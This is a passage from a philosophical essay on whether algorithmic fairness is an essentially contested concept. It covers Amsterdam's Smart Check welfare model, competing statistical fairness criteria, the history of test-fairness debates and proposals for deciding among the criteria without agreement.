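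The city tested the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff reinvestigated the flagged cases without consequences for the applicants. By the city's own criterion, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Caseworkers had shown different biases. They were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and apparently less likely to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones.

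Developers then retrained the model, giving more weight to past cases of Western nationals who had deserved investigation and non-Western nationals who had not, and less weight to the rest. This weakened the link in the training data between being non-Western and deserving investigation. Afterwards the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost the same.

Retraining widened other gaps. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that difference grew. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong also widened substantially. Lighthouse Reports calls such a trade-off mathematically guaranteed, which is too strong, because the impossibility results don't prevent a developer from narrowing several gaps at once.

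In the summer of 2023 the city used the retrained model on all incoming applications. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them, and was hardly better than the old process at finding applications that deserved investigation. In late November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the project.

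The model flagged too many people, probably because its threshold suited the training data but was too low for everyday use. More than half of the cases in the training data were labelled as deserving investigation, whereas the old process had flagged only about 7% of applicants. Raising the threshold could have fixed this, but Lighthouse Reports found the reversal between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants harder to explain.

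A tool can stop satisfying a fairness criterion when the population changes, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a tool has false positive rates of 20% for group A and 15.4% for group B. With base rates of 50% and 35%, it wrongly flags 10% of each group and so satisfies Amsterdam's criterion. If it is then used where the base rate is 10% in both groups, it wrongly flags 18% of group A and 14% of group B. Conforming to a criterion therefore requires repeated testing, and an audit of old data may be out of date by the time anyone relies on it.

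Smart Check still gives the conformity route some support. Officials had said in advance what they would measure, so the pilot gave them a clear reason to stop without anyone having to prove what fairness is. But the criterion covered only the gaps they looked for. They had corrected the model for nationality but had not tried to correct it for sex or parenthood.

### How to tell whether conformity has lasted

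The four-fifths rule governed how federal agencies reviewed hiring for more than 45 years, through several changes of government. For much of that time, employers and applicants argued over matters within the rule, such as whether a test was valid or which practice had caused a disparity. The ratio was a considerable success, although few people would defend it as the meaning of fairness. Gallie's version of conformity does not require them to, so the survival of rival views is no objection to this route.

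This kind of conformity is weak because people who had only gone along with the rule were free to drop it. The officials who turned against it in 2025 and 2026 held a different view of discrimination from their predecessors and had gained the power to act on it. They had not discovered a new fact about selection rates. A rule lasts in a stronger sense if people who dislike it keep it even when they could change it, because they value having a common rule more than getting their own way. Drivers readily keep traffic rules for this reason, but no fairness criterion has yet lasted in this way.

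The habit of calculating impact ratios may outlast the EEOC's Guidelines. If the EEOC rescinds them, employers in New York City will still have to publish the ratios, state and private claims will still give other employers a reason to calculate them, and vendors will have little reason to remove the calculation from their software. Researchers could check in a few years whether employers outside the city still use the ratio, and whether they ever replace a tool because of it.

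## Splitting fairness into several concepts

The conformity route requires people to follow a criterion that they may think is wrong, whereas splitting fairness into several concepts does not. If calibration, equalised odds and demographic parity answer different questions, each can be the right answer to its own question, and the only mistake was to call all three "fairness".

The three criteria seem to address different questions. A judge who wants to interpret a risk score is asking about calibration, a harmless defendant who fears being flagged is asking about equalised odds, and a county official who wants to know what share of each group the tool flags is asking about demographic parity. According to the impossibility results, the answers can't all be what people would like, but this needn't be a paradox, any more than it is a paradox that no car is the fastest, the cheapest and the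 roomiest.

Gallie recommended splitting radically confused concepts. If fairness in classification is one of them, people should have little left to argue about once each criterion has its own name.

### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan use separate names in their textbook:

| Label | Condition | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Knowing people's group does not help to predict their score | Demographic parity |
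| Separation | Among people with the same outcome, knowing their group does not help to predict their score | Equalised odds |
| Sufficiency | Among people with the same score, knowing their group does not help to predict their outcome | Calibration, in the weaker form |

For a yes-or-no classifier, the prediction takes the place of the score.

These labels describe a statistical relationship without implying that it is good. A developer and a critic can agree that a tool satisfies separation without agreeing that it is fair. The labels also make it easier to see how similar two of the criteria are. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018) point out in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* that swapping the score and the outcome turns separation into sufficiency.

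A score satisfies "sufficiency" if, once the score is known, knowing someone's group adds no information about the outcome. Even a very crude tool can meet this condition. The term is therefore not quite neutral, because it might suggest that a score is good enough for making decisions.

### Predictions and allocations

In 2022 Beigang proposed splitting algorithmic fairness into two concepts that correspond to two stages of a decision. In the first stage, a system predicts something about a person, and the aim is accuracy. Predictive fairness requires these predictions to be free of systematic errors about any group. In the second stage, somebody uses the prediction to distribute a benefit or a burden, and allocative fairness requires that distribution to be just.

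Accurate prediction and just distribution can each fail without the other. Suppose a clinic correctly predicts that older patients will benefit slightly less from a scarce drug, and gives every dose to younger ones. The older patients could reasonably call that distribution unjust. Another clinic might underestimate how much one group needs the drug but have enough for everybody, so the error would deprive nobody of treatment.

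This distinction resembles Hellman's contrast between what a judge should believe and how the judge should act. It removes some of the apparent conflict, because calibration is a natural requirement for predictions, while demographic parity concerns who receives what. Reich and Vijaykumar's method combines calibrated scores with decisions that have equal error rates.

Equalised odds and demographic parity can both apply to the same allocation, but no useful classifier satisfies both when base rates differ between groups. So two people can both specify that they mean allocative fairness and still want incompatible decisions.

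### Professions and settings

People from different professions may also mean different things by "fair". A lawyer who calls a risk score unfair may mean that defendants can't challenge it, while a statistician may mean that its error rates are unequal. In *This Thing Called Fairness*, Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues (2019) argue that researchers who work together on software often use the same word for topics that their disciplines study differently. When asked to be more precise, they tend to use their own discipline's approach and expect its rigour to convince everyone else. Mulligan and colleagues partly blame unclear terms for the bitterness of the COMPAS debate.

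Their remedy is a "fairness analytic", a set of dimensions along which people can spell out what they mean by fairness. They hope it will prevent needless arguments, help people cooperate without a consensus, and draw attention to the political choices designers make when they turn a value into a formula. They don't expect it to produce one proper conception of fairness.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, go further and ask each setting to justify its own criterion. Their method has two steps. An assessor first asks what the concept of fairness is for, and chooses the conception that best serves this purpose in the setting. The assessor then turns that conception into something measurable. The results vary:

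- **Loans.** On one reading of Rawls, a bank should look at whatever most affects the worst-off group. Simulations by Lydia Liu and colleagues found that equalising approval rates can harm a disadvantaged group, because some of its members receive loans they can't repay, and a default costs them more than a refusal would have. The bank should therefore equalise false positive rates, where a false positive is a loan to someone who will default.
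- **Medical diagnosis.** Missed cases may do the most harm, so false negative rates may matter most.
- **Car insurance.** If the purpose is to share the cost of bad luck among people who face similar risks, drivers who pay the same premium should have the same expected claims, whatever their group. This is a form of sufficiency.
- **Health insurance.** If the purpose is to share the risks themselves, everyone should pay the same.

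A bank that equalises false positive rates and a car insurer that satisfies sufficiency need not disagree about fairness. Some apparent disputes are probably like this, with each side generalising from the setting it knows best.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp also ask when splitting a concept is worthwhile, since distinctions are easy to invent. It would help nobody to have one concept of justice for decision procedures whose names begin with A to M and another for the rest. A useful split reflects a real difference, such as that between a just procedure and a just result. Choosing employees by lottery, for example, gives everyone the same chance but ignores their merits. By this standard, calibration and equalised odds should have separate names, because interpreting a score and distributing the burden of mistakes are different tasks.

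Specifying the setting does not always settle which criterion to use, though. Suppose yearly claims average £600 per driver in group A and £400 in group B. If drivers share only the cost of bad luck, group A pays an average of £600 and group B £400. If they also share the cost of differences in risk, everyone pays £500, and group B pays £100 more than its expected claims. Someone who wants to help the worst-off might prefer the flat premium if group A is poorer. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp acknowledge this kind of conflict and expect such choices to remain difficult. They advise assessors to say which conception they chose and why.

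### What people mean by "bias"

"Bias" is at least as ambiguous as "fairness". In *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) used software to group the abstracts of 6,520 articles by topic, and found 18 topics and two broad conceptions of bias. On the technical conception, bias affects how well a system performs, and some researchers treat it as an adjustable statistical parameter rather than a fault. On the sociotechnical conception, bias concerns a system's social and ethical consequences. The method detects words that occur together, so it can't show exactly what each author meant. Jarrahi and colleagues call for a more cohesive understanding of bias, not a permanent split.

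Lindloff and Siegert (2025), in *Defining bias in AI-systems*, separate the technical sense of "bias", a constant that shifts the point at which an artificial neuron responds, from social bias. They divide social bias into discrimination and equitable differentiation. Discrimination treats people differently because of something irrelevant, such as a job applicant's sex. Equitable differentiation responds to relevant differences. They imagine a model that uses data on every child in the world to design a single curriculum. Even with complete data, it may be unfair to expect a physically disabled boy and a girl who cannot speak in some situations to learn the same things at the same speed.

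Separating bias as a neuron's constant from bias as prejudice is useful and loses nothing, since nobody who worries about racial bias means that constant. The distinction between discrimination and differentiation helps less, because people disagree about which facts are relevant. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, people may disagree about whether a defendant's earlier arrest there is a relevant fact or a product of the patrols. They will then also disagree about whether a tool that counts the arrest discriminates or differentiates.

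### Banning the word "fair"

A philosophical test can help determine whether splitting a concept would end a dispute. Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* begins with a story by William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of it, then on its right, behind it and on its left. Once people distinguish these two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

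Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because people disagree about what a word means. To test for this, he bans the word and has the parties look for a sentence in their remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about and that was part of the original argument. If they find one, the dispute was not merely verbal. They can also replace the word with several new ones, such as "fair₁" and "fair₂", and see whether any disagreement remains.

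In the COMPAS dispute, the ban on "fair" would have to cover "biased" and "discriminatory" too, or people would use those instead. Without these words, both sides can still accept all the published figures and disagree about whether a court should use the tool to decide who stays in jail before trial. A supporter might point to the similar predictive values, and an opponent to the unequal false positive rates. This disagreement doesn't depend on the word "fair", so it isn't merely verbal.

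Chalmers points out that a dispute over the same sentence can be verbal between some people and substantive between others. Suppose a journalist and a statistician both want the court to keep COMPAS, raise its threshold and publish every error rate. If they argue about whether it is "biased", banning the word may leave them with nothing to discuss. Some of the public argument about COMPAS was probably verbal in this way.

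Someone who favours splitting could reply that "should" is ambiguous too. One person may mean what the law requires, and the other what would be best overall. Banning "should" would clear up that misunderstanding. But if both mean what the court ought to do, all things considered, they may have no simpler words for restating the question. Chalmers thinks such cases may reveal concepts too basic to define in other terms, but he does not conclude that disputes about them are empty.

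The court must also decide whom to detain. In the example of two groups of a hundred people, a court that detains everyone flagged would detain 16 more members of group B if it switched from the calibrated tool to the one with equal error rates, even if the tools were renamed "sufficient" and "separate". A report can include every statistic, but applying one decision rule to one population produces only one set of detentions.

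### Competing for the word

People can have good reasons to argue about a word even when they agree on the facts. Chalmers gives the example of "torture". Whether people call an act torture may greatly affect their attitude to it, even if everyone knows what happened. The word "fair" has a similar influence. If a tool is known as fair, its vendor will find it easier to sell, and an applicant it rejects will find it harder to persuade anyone that something went wrong.

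Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, call this kind of argument a metalinguistic negotiation. People use a word in competing ways, often without realising it, and so promote their own view of how everyone should use it. Suppose a vendor calls a tool fair, meaning that it is calibrated, and a defendant's lawyer says it is not fair, meaning that its error rates are unequal. Each is right in their own sense of the word, but they still disagree about which standard deserves the authority that the word carries.

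Philosophers have often inferred that if two people really disagree about whether something is good, they must mean the same thing by "good". Plunkett and Sundell reject this inference. Their argument weakens the case for splitting, because finding two meanings no longer shows that a dispute is empty. It also creates a problem for Gallie, because people who really disagree may not share a concept. In their later *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, Plunkett and Sundell emphasise that they can block the inference without proving that any particular dispute is a negotiation about words.

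Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, replies that metalinguistic negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. The COMPAS case supports her claim that they are not necessary, because a prosecutor and a defence lawyer could disagree about detaining someone without caring what anybody calls fair. So although negotiation over the word explains why the public dispute continues after new labels are introduced, people may also disagree directly about what to do.

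New labels also face a practical difficulty. The book chapter *Chalmers's Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control* accepts that banning a word can help, but objects that the method assumes we control what our words mean. Even if researchers agree to write "separation" in their papers, journalists can still ask whether a tool is fair, and each side will still want the answer to favour its own criterion.

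### The dispute over fair tests, 1966 to 1976

American psychologists had a very similar argument half a century earlier. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, people asked whether the tests used by colleges and employers discriminated against Black applicants. Hutchinson and Mitchell trace the definitions of fairness that followed.

T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the Educational Testing Service, published the first formal definition of test bias. Her definition uses a single line to predict all students' college grades from their test scores. The test is biased if the line consistently predicts grades that are too high or too low for some group. When Cleary compared SAT scores with grades at three colleges, she found little evidence of bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they received.

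Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test could pass Cleary's check and still make different kinds of error at different rates in the two groups. He proposed that the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed should be the same for every group. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that people who would succeed should have the same chance of selection whatever their group. Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced the same condition in 2016 as "equality of opportunity", and it is one of the two conditions of equalised odds.

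The two-group example shows how much these definitions differ. Suppose a positive prediction is now an offer of a college place, and the outcome is success at college. The college makes 50 offers to group A, where 50 people would succeed. In group B, 35 would succeed:

| Definition | Closest criterion today | Offers to group B by a tool that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary | Calibration | 25 |
| Thorndike | None | 35 |
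| Cole | Equal true positive rates | 41 |
| Equal selection rates | Demographic parity | 50 |

The figure for Cole comes from the tool with equal error rates. Other tools could meet her definition with a different number of offers.

Richard Darlington put the rival ideas into a common form in 1971. Write r(G, S) for the correlation between group and test score, r(G, Y) for the correlation between group and later performance, and r(S, Y) for the correlation between score and performance. He compared four definitions:

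- Cleary's: r(G, S) = r(G, Y) / r(S, Y)
- Thorndike's: r(G, S) = r(G, Y)
- One that resembles equalised odds: r(G, S) = r(G, Y) × r(S, Y)
- One that resembles demographic parity: r(G, S) = 0

If performance has a correlation of 0.2 with group and 0.5 with test score, a fair test score must have a correlation with group of 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 or 0, depending on the definition. Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions agree only if the test predicts performance perfectly or performance is uncorrelated with group. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem had the same two exceptions 45 years later. The older definitions match today's criteria exactly only under special assumptions about how the data are distributed, because correlation doesn't capture every kind of statistical dependence.

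Thorndike's value lies between the values for Cleary's definition and the definition that resembles equalised odds, but Darlington warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody". He suggested replacing "cultural fairness" with "cultural optimality", much as Chalmers later recommended banning a troublesome word. An institution would decide how much it valued selecting members of a particular group, express that as a number k, and choose the test that best served both that aim and accuracy. The new term made the disagreement clearer but didn't settle what k should be.

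In 1976 Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick examined the competing definitions in an article for a special issue of the *Journal of Educational Measurement*. They added matching conditions for people who are rejected, which turned Cole's definition into equalised odds. But they recommended neither this nor the corresponding version of predictive parity, partly because they wrongly believed that equalised odds required equal base rates. They also argued that rules based on group parity could permit the discrimination they were meant to correct. They wanted institutions to assign a value to each possible outcome, including the social benefit of reducing disadvantage, and to choose the policy with the highest expected value. As with Darlington's k, the method itself did not determine these values.

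Other participants also concluded that the dispute was about values. John Hunter and Frank Schmidt connected the definitions to ethical positions such as individualism and proportional representation. After the special issue, research on mathematical definitions of test fairness mostly stopped. In 2001, Cole wrote that three decades of research had produced no analysis that could show unequivocally whether a test was fair.

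### Predictive bias and fairness in later standards

Psychologists did find narrower questions they could answer. In 1979 Janice Scheuneman called a test question unbiased if people of the same ability are equally likely to answer it correctly, whatever their group. Test developers still check for this and may remove questions that fail.

The profession also gave Cleary's question its own name, "predictive bias". The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology's *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018) uses the term for systematic over- or underprediction of a group's performance. "Fairness" has become a broader term. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional bodies publish jointly, defined it in 2014 as responsiveness to individuals and testing conditions, so that scores support valid interpretations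 for their intended uses. Cook's *2014 Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* describes fairness on this approach as a fundamental validity issue. A test might predict equally well for men and women but still be unfair to a blind candidate who had no accessible version.

Because of this separation, two psychologists who disagree about whether a test is fair can check it for predictive bias with the same method and expect the same answer. The check is only as good as the measure of later performance, as Thorndike had warned, and that measure may itself be biased.

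Splitting fairness into several concepts did not produce agreement about fairness itself. The Center for Assessment's *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing* reports that the definition of fairness changed significantly between the 1999 and 2014 editions of the *Standards*, and that a new edition is in preparation. *Doing Justice to Fairness* notes that professionals still do not generally agree on how fairness relates to validity, and argues for a pluralistic approach.

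The separation also left employers and colleges with the same choice as before. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, show that a test can measure ability in the same way in every group and still produce unequal error rates. Suppose that highly able and moderately able applicants are all qualified for a job, and that 90% of the highly able and 60% of the moderately able pass the test, whatever their group. If group A has 40 highly able and 20 moderately able applicants, 48 of its 60 qualified applicants pass, or 80%. If group B has 10 highly able and 20 moderately able applicants, 21 of its 30 pass, or 70%. The rates differ because a larger share of group B's qualified applicants are near the borderline, which is again the problem of infra-marginality.

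Psychologists can agree that this test measures ability without bias and still disagree about whether an employer should use it, lower the pass mark or look for another test. In 1991 Congress banned adjusting the scores by race but left the other options open.

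## Explaining why the dispute persists

The impossibility results look ideal for the explanatory route, which tries to show why the dispute had to arise without settling it. Gallie wanted a proof or explanation of why a contest is necessary "relative to certain explanatory conditions", and the theorems have exact conditions, namely that base rates differ between groups and that the classifier is informative but imperfect.

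### The theorems and Kant's antinomies

Gallie's model for this route was Kant's treatment of the antinomies. Kant thought that the apparent proofs that the world had a beginning and that it had none both rest on the mistake of treating the world as a whole as an object with a definite extent, although nobody could ever experience it as one. People who give up that assumption can reject both conclusions, but each argument will still seem convincing to them, just as the moon still looks larger near the horizon to an astronomer who knows that it isn't.

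The debate about classifiers has a similar pattern. Each side starts from an attractive idea and reasons correctly to a demand that excludes the other side's. But the theorems do less than Kant hoped to do. They prove only that, under certain conditions, a classifier can't have both calibration and equalised odds. They don't prove that fairness requires either one, or reveal a mistake that the two sides share. Raghavan, who helped to prove one of them, writes in *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* that they offer "an explanation, though not necessarily a resolution" of the COMPAS story.

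The theorems explain why no imperfect replacement for COMPAS, human or automated, would have satisfied both ProPublica and Northpointe while the base rates differed. They don't explain why informed people rank the criteria differently. If everyone who understood the theorems put calibration first, the theorems would still be true, but nobody would be arguing about which criterion to adopt.

### Why informed people rank the criteria differently

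The dispute persists partly because decision-makers and the people they judge want different things from a score, a point Raghavan takes from Narayanan. Professional habits matter too. Specialists in risk assessment had largely settled on calibration, and some of them defended it by appealing to the standards for educational tests. But interests and habits can't be the whole explanation, because philosophers with nothing at stake in a bail hearing also disagree.

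People may also start from different ideas of justice. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka (2026), in *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction*, distinguish six conceptions by asking what people are owed, on what basis, and who is owed it. They then imagine how each conception would redesign COMPAS:

| Conception of justice | What the system would do |
|---|---|
| Capitalist | Put a price on release, much as American bail already does |
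| Socialist | Assess needs that detention would leave unmet, such as those of a single parent's child |
| Fundamental rights | Record the grounds for detention so that the defendant can challenge them |
| Utilitarian | Predict reoffending, and weigh the harm of release against the harm of detention |
| Communitarian | Apply the community's own standards, perhaps with its members taking part |
| Social justice | Let the groups most affected decide what to measure and whether to use a system at all |

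Only the utilitarian version makes prediction central, and Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka think COMPAS comes closest to it. They see the controversy as a clash between a utilitarian design and critics who appealed to fundamental rights or social justice. Their account fits the objection to detaining people for what they might do, since a defendant can contest an accusation about the past but not a forecast. It fits the dispute over calibration and equalised odds less well. Hedden, for example, defends calibration because he thinks it is fair to individuals, not because it maximises total well-being.

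Gallie accepted that explaining why different aspects of democracy appeal to different groups would take psychology or social history, but he still saw room for reasons. Although people's backgrounds help explain how they weight the parts of a complex achievement, an argument can give them good grounds to change their minds.

The theorems prove that people must choose between the criteria when base rates differ. The complexity of fairness makes it likely, but not certain, that they will choose differently. Even for the Christian life, his best example, Gallie wrote that meeting his other conditions made it extremely likely, but did not entail, that people would contest the concept. Neither the theorems nor the complexity of fairness establishes that the disagreement will be endless.

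### When the base rates are equal

The choice between fairness criteria is necessary only while base rates differ. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) warns that people misunderstand an impossibility theorem if they leave out its conditions.

The conflict also weakens gradually as base rates converge. Suppose a tool has a predictive value of 80% and a true positive rate of 60% in both groups. With base rates of 50% and 35%, Chouldechova's identity requires false positive rates of 15% and 8%. If the first group's base rate fell to 40%, its false positive rate would fall to 10%, and at 35% the gap would disappear.

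With equal base rates, a yes-or-no classifier that satisfies equalised odds automatically satisfies predictive parity and demographic parity as well. The three sides could then approve the same tool. They would still approve of it for different reasons, though, and they could disagree about other tools. Suppose an employer interviews everyone whom a tool gives more than a 50% chance of doing well in a job:

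| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Applicants who would do well | 40 | 40 |
| Interviewed, all with a score of 75% | 40 | 20 |
| Interviewed and would do well | 30 | 15 |
| Score of everyone else | 17% | 31% |
| Not interviewed but would do well | 10 | 25 |

Every score is accurate, so the tool is calibrated. Yet a good applicant from group A has a 75% chance of an interview, and one from group B has a 38% chance. A supporter of equalised odds would call this unfair. A supporter of calibration could answer that the employer has less information about group B and is using it honestly. No theorem makes this gap unavoidable, and the employer could perhaps close it by collecting better information. The two sides still disagree about whether the present tool is fair, which shows that the difference in meaning doesn't depend on the impossibility results.

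### Is the conflict here to stay?

People who accept the same theorems draw very different lessons from them. *Predictably unequal*, an article about clinical prediction, suggests two. One is that unfairness is inevitable, if it just means unequal results on the various measures. The other is that the measures are only a limited guide to fairness, because even fair decisions, if they are possible in principle, will sometimes produce unequal results.

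Sahlgren (2024), in *What's Impossible about Algorithmic Fairness?*, traces the rival assessments to points of disagreement and asks in what sense fairness is unattainable if it requires both of the conflicting conditions. Political philosophers distinguish hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and nature, from soft ones, such as institutions, money and motivation, which people can change. The theorem is a hard constraint, but unequal base rates are not, since no law of nature keeps one group poorer or more often arrested than another. Sahlgren is therefore cautiously optimistic that people could achieve fairness over time by removing the inequalities that feed into local decisions. He expects this to be easier for models that cover a small population than for models meant to work everywhere.

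Erman, Furendal and Möller (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*, agree that feasibility matters but object that it can't determine which principles to adopt. Almost any demanding ideal is achievable in a small enough setting. A city might prefer a model that covers everybody but leaves some inequality in base rates over one that satisfies both criteria in a single district. It might also accept less fairness now for the sake of more later. That could mean waiting for next year's data or for much longer, and either would be too late for a defendant with a hearing tomorrow.

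They also ask when unequal base rates matter. Differences between men and women seem important, but differences between people with large and small feet do not. Explaining why requires a view about which inequalities are unjust, which is much of what the parties disagree about. Erman and colleagues warn against treating today's obstacles as limits on what justice can demand, because people once thought it infeasible to abolish slavery or give women the vote.

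### Green's way out

Green comes closest to Kant's solution, because he looks for an assumption that both sides share. He finds that both judge fairness at a single decision, such as whether to release a defendant. Those who choose calibration and declare the matter settled take for granted the inequalities that existed before the decision and the harm that follows it, as do those who balance the criteria against each other.

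To show why this is too narrow, Green imagines a perfect risk assessment. It would satisfy both calibration and equalised odds, so the two would no longer conflict. But if discrimination and poverty had put more Black people at high risk of committing crimes, a court that followed the tool would still jail a larger share of Black defendants. In his view, the court would be punishing Black communities for conditions that others had unjustly imposed on them.

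He takes his alternative from three theorists of equality, Elizabeth Anderson, Martha Minow and Joseph Fishkin, who faced similar dilemmas. American colleges, for instance, seem to have to choose between judging all applicants by one standard, which perpetuates unequal schooling, and giving some applicants special treatment. Green draws two responses from their work:

- **The relational response** reduces the inequality before the decision. Better schools for Black children would narrow the gap in qualifications. In criminal justice, access to education, welfare and affordable housing can reduce crime, and legislators can repeal offences that earlier governments created to subjugate minorities.
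- **The structural response** reduces what depends on the decision. Admission would matter less if people without degrees could also live comfortably. In criminal justice, courts could detain fewer people and offer help to those at high risk.

Officials would choose such reforms first, and only then ask whether an algorithm could help, perhaps by finding people whose criminal records they can expunge. Green still thinks the usual methods, including the statistical criteria, are appropriate when a decision neither reflects a social hierarchy nor makes one worse.

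His relational response is meant to remove the difference in base rates on which the theorems depend. If it succeeded completely, the base rates would be equal and the criteria could all be met at once. Some disagreement about fairness could remain even then, as the employer's tool shows, but it would concern gaps that better information might close.

The structural response leaves the base rates unequal, so the theorems still apply, as Raghavan points out, but it changes who has reason to complain. In the example of two groups of a hundred people, the calibrated tool wrongly flags 20% of the harmless people in group A and 8% of those in group B. If a flag leads to jail, group A has the stronger complaint. If a flag leads instead to help with housing, and the people who would otherwise be arrested are the ones who need it, group B has the stronger complaint, because the tool misses 43% of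 those people in group B and 20% in group A. Green could fairly reply that missing out on help is much less bad than being wrongly jailed. A government could also offer the help to everyone, if it could afford to.

Green's approach therefore shifts the dispute more than it resolves it. People who stop arguing about error rates will have to argue about which inequalities are unjust, what caused them and who should pay to remove them. Green cites Gallie in his conclusion, calls social justice essentially contested, and acknowledges that his approach doesn't escape all normative conflict. People with broad and narrow views of discrimination disagree even about the first question in his method, whether a disparity reflects a social hierarchy. Green wants disadvantaged communities to have a significant voice in answering it.

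Moving the dispute can still be worthwhile, because people who disagree about criteria may agree about a reform. Green reports that several American jurisdictions stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and saw no increase in reoffending. People who disagree about whether COMPAS is fair could support that policy, and fewer people would be jailed because of a risk score.

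### What recognising the contest might do

If the dispute is permanent, knowing this might change how people behave. Gallie distinguishes knowing that one has opponents, as any football fan does, from recognising that having opponents is an essential part of the activity. He hoped that this recognition would improve arguments. People will probably underestimate a rival view if they regard it as mad or wicked, but expecting it to last gives them a reason to treat it as a permanent source of useful criticism. A defender of calibration might use equalised odds to look for people whom the scores serve badly, without accepting it as a requirement.

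Gallie also saw a danger in recognising that a concept is essentially contested. People who think theirs is the only reasonable view can hope to convert everyone by argument, but if they learn that this will never happen, they may decide "to damn the heretics and to exterminate the unwanted". Gallie gives three replies. Advocates of reason have always brought danger as well as enlightenment. Evil people want quick victories and wouldn't wait for argument to work. And even if recognising that a concept is contested did lead to persecution, it would not justify it.

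The last reply is correct but doesn't remove the worry, which was about what people would do, not what they would be entitled to do. Gallie can't dismiss the danger just because it is a prediction about behaviour, since his hope that arguments will improve is partly one too. He gives no evidence for either prediction.

In disputes about classifiers, the more likely danger is that people stop giving reasons. For example, a vendor could say that fairness is contested and then pick whichever criterion its product already meets. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka worry about a less overt form of suppression, the "spiral of silence", in which people with minority views keep quiet, making those views seem rarer than they are and even harder to express. They cite a study by Pippa Norris, who found signs of this among political scientists whether the dominant culture leaned left or right. To counter it, they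 want reviewers to judge whether an argument is sound, not whether it is socially acceptable.

Campaigners have used the theorems to argue for abandoning a practice. Raghavan describes a brief to the Pennsylvania Supreme Court by Rashida Richardson and colleagues, who opposed risk assessment in Philadelphia's bail system partly by arguing that no technical method could reconcile the different measures of racial fairness. But the same conflict between measures arises when judges predict risk without a tool. Rejecting the tool while keeping the judges therefore requires a further argument, such as that courts shouldn't base detention on predictions at all.

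### Deciding without agreement

In Gallie's championship example, a wavering supporter who could stay uncommitted for ever would have no good reason to change sides, but Gallie points out that people often have to choose. Courts and lenders likewise have to choose a definition of fairness.

The most modest proposal is for designers to state which understanding of fairness they have adopted. Jacobs and Wallach's account of contested constructs supports this, since nobody can judge a measure without knowing what it is meant to measure. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka add that designers should know the alternatives, and could build contrasting designs for people to compare, which would clarify the choice without making it for them. For example, a court might apply two criteria to the same hundred cases and see which defendants would be released under each.

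The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong argued in 2020 that choosing a criterion means choosing between competing values, so people should treat it as a political question, not a technical one. He adapted a procedure that Norman Daniels and James Sabin had devised for rationing health care. It requires decision-makers to publish their choice and their reasons, and to rely only on reasons that the people affected could accept as relevant. They must also hear appeals and revise the decision in light of new arguments, and an authority makes sure they do all this. Green would have the public also decide whether to use an algorithm and how to reform the policy it serves.

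Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka likewise suggest that designers should imitate politics, where people who understand equality differently discuss it, negotiate, vote and then write a working definition into law. They contrast this with "jury learning", which builds dissenting views into a machine learning model without deliberation or negotiation. Deliberation and voting suit public bodies better than companies. As Raghavan notes, voters can debate how the courts should treat defendants, but it is less clear how a profit-making firm should settle such questions, or why it would benefit from doing so.

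A vote also reveals less about what people think is fair than it seems to. Suppose three equal groups of voters rank the criteria like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Calibration | Equalised odds | Demographic parity |
| Group 2 | Equalised odds | Demographic parity | Calibration |
| Group 3 | Demographic parity | Calibration | Equalised odds |

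Suppose two thirds of a group prefer calibration to equalised odds, two thirds prefer equalised odds to demographic parity, and two thirds prefer demographic parity to calibration. If the group votes on two criteria at a time and drops the loser, whoever sets the order of the votes can decide which criterion wins.

There is little evidence that procedures like these win acceptance. Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka make a conceptual argument and do not test it empirically. Raghavan describes tools by Bowen Yu and colleagues that let designers explore the trade-offs between criteria and helped them express their values. The tools are useful before a decision, but this work doesn't show whether people who wanted a different criterion would accept the result. Amsterdam's experience is mildly discouraging, since members of the advisory council the city consulted objected to Smart Check. A better test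 would have several groups reach the same decision by different procedures, then compare how willing those who had wanted a different outcome were to abide by it.

Even a good result in such a test would be evidence that people accept a criterion, not that they agree about fairness. A public defender who loses the argument over a county's criterion might think the county listened and follow the criterion in every case, yet still tell the next council that the criterion is unfair.
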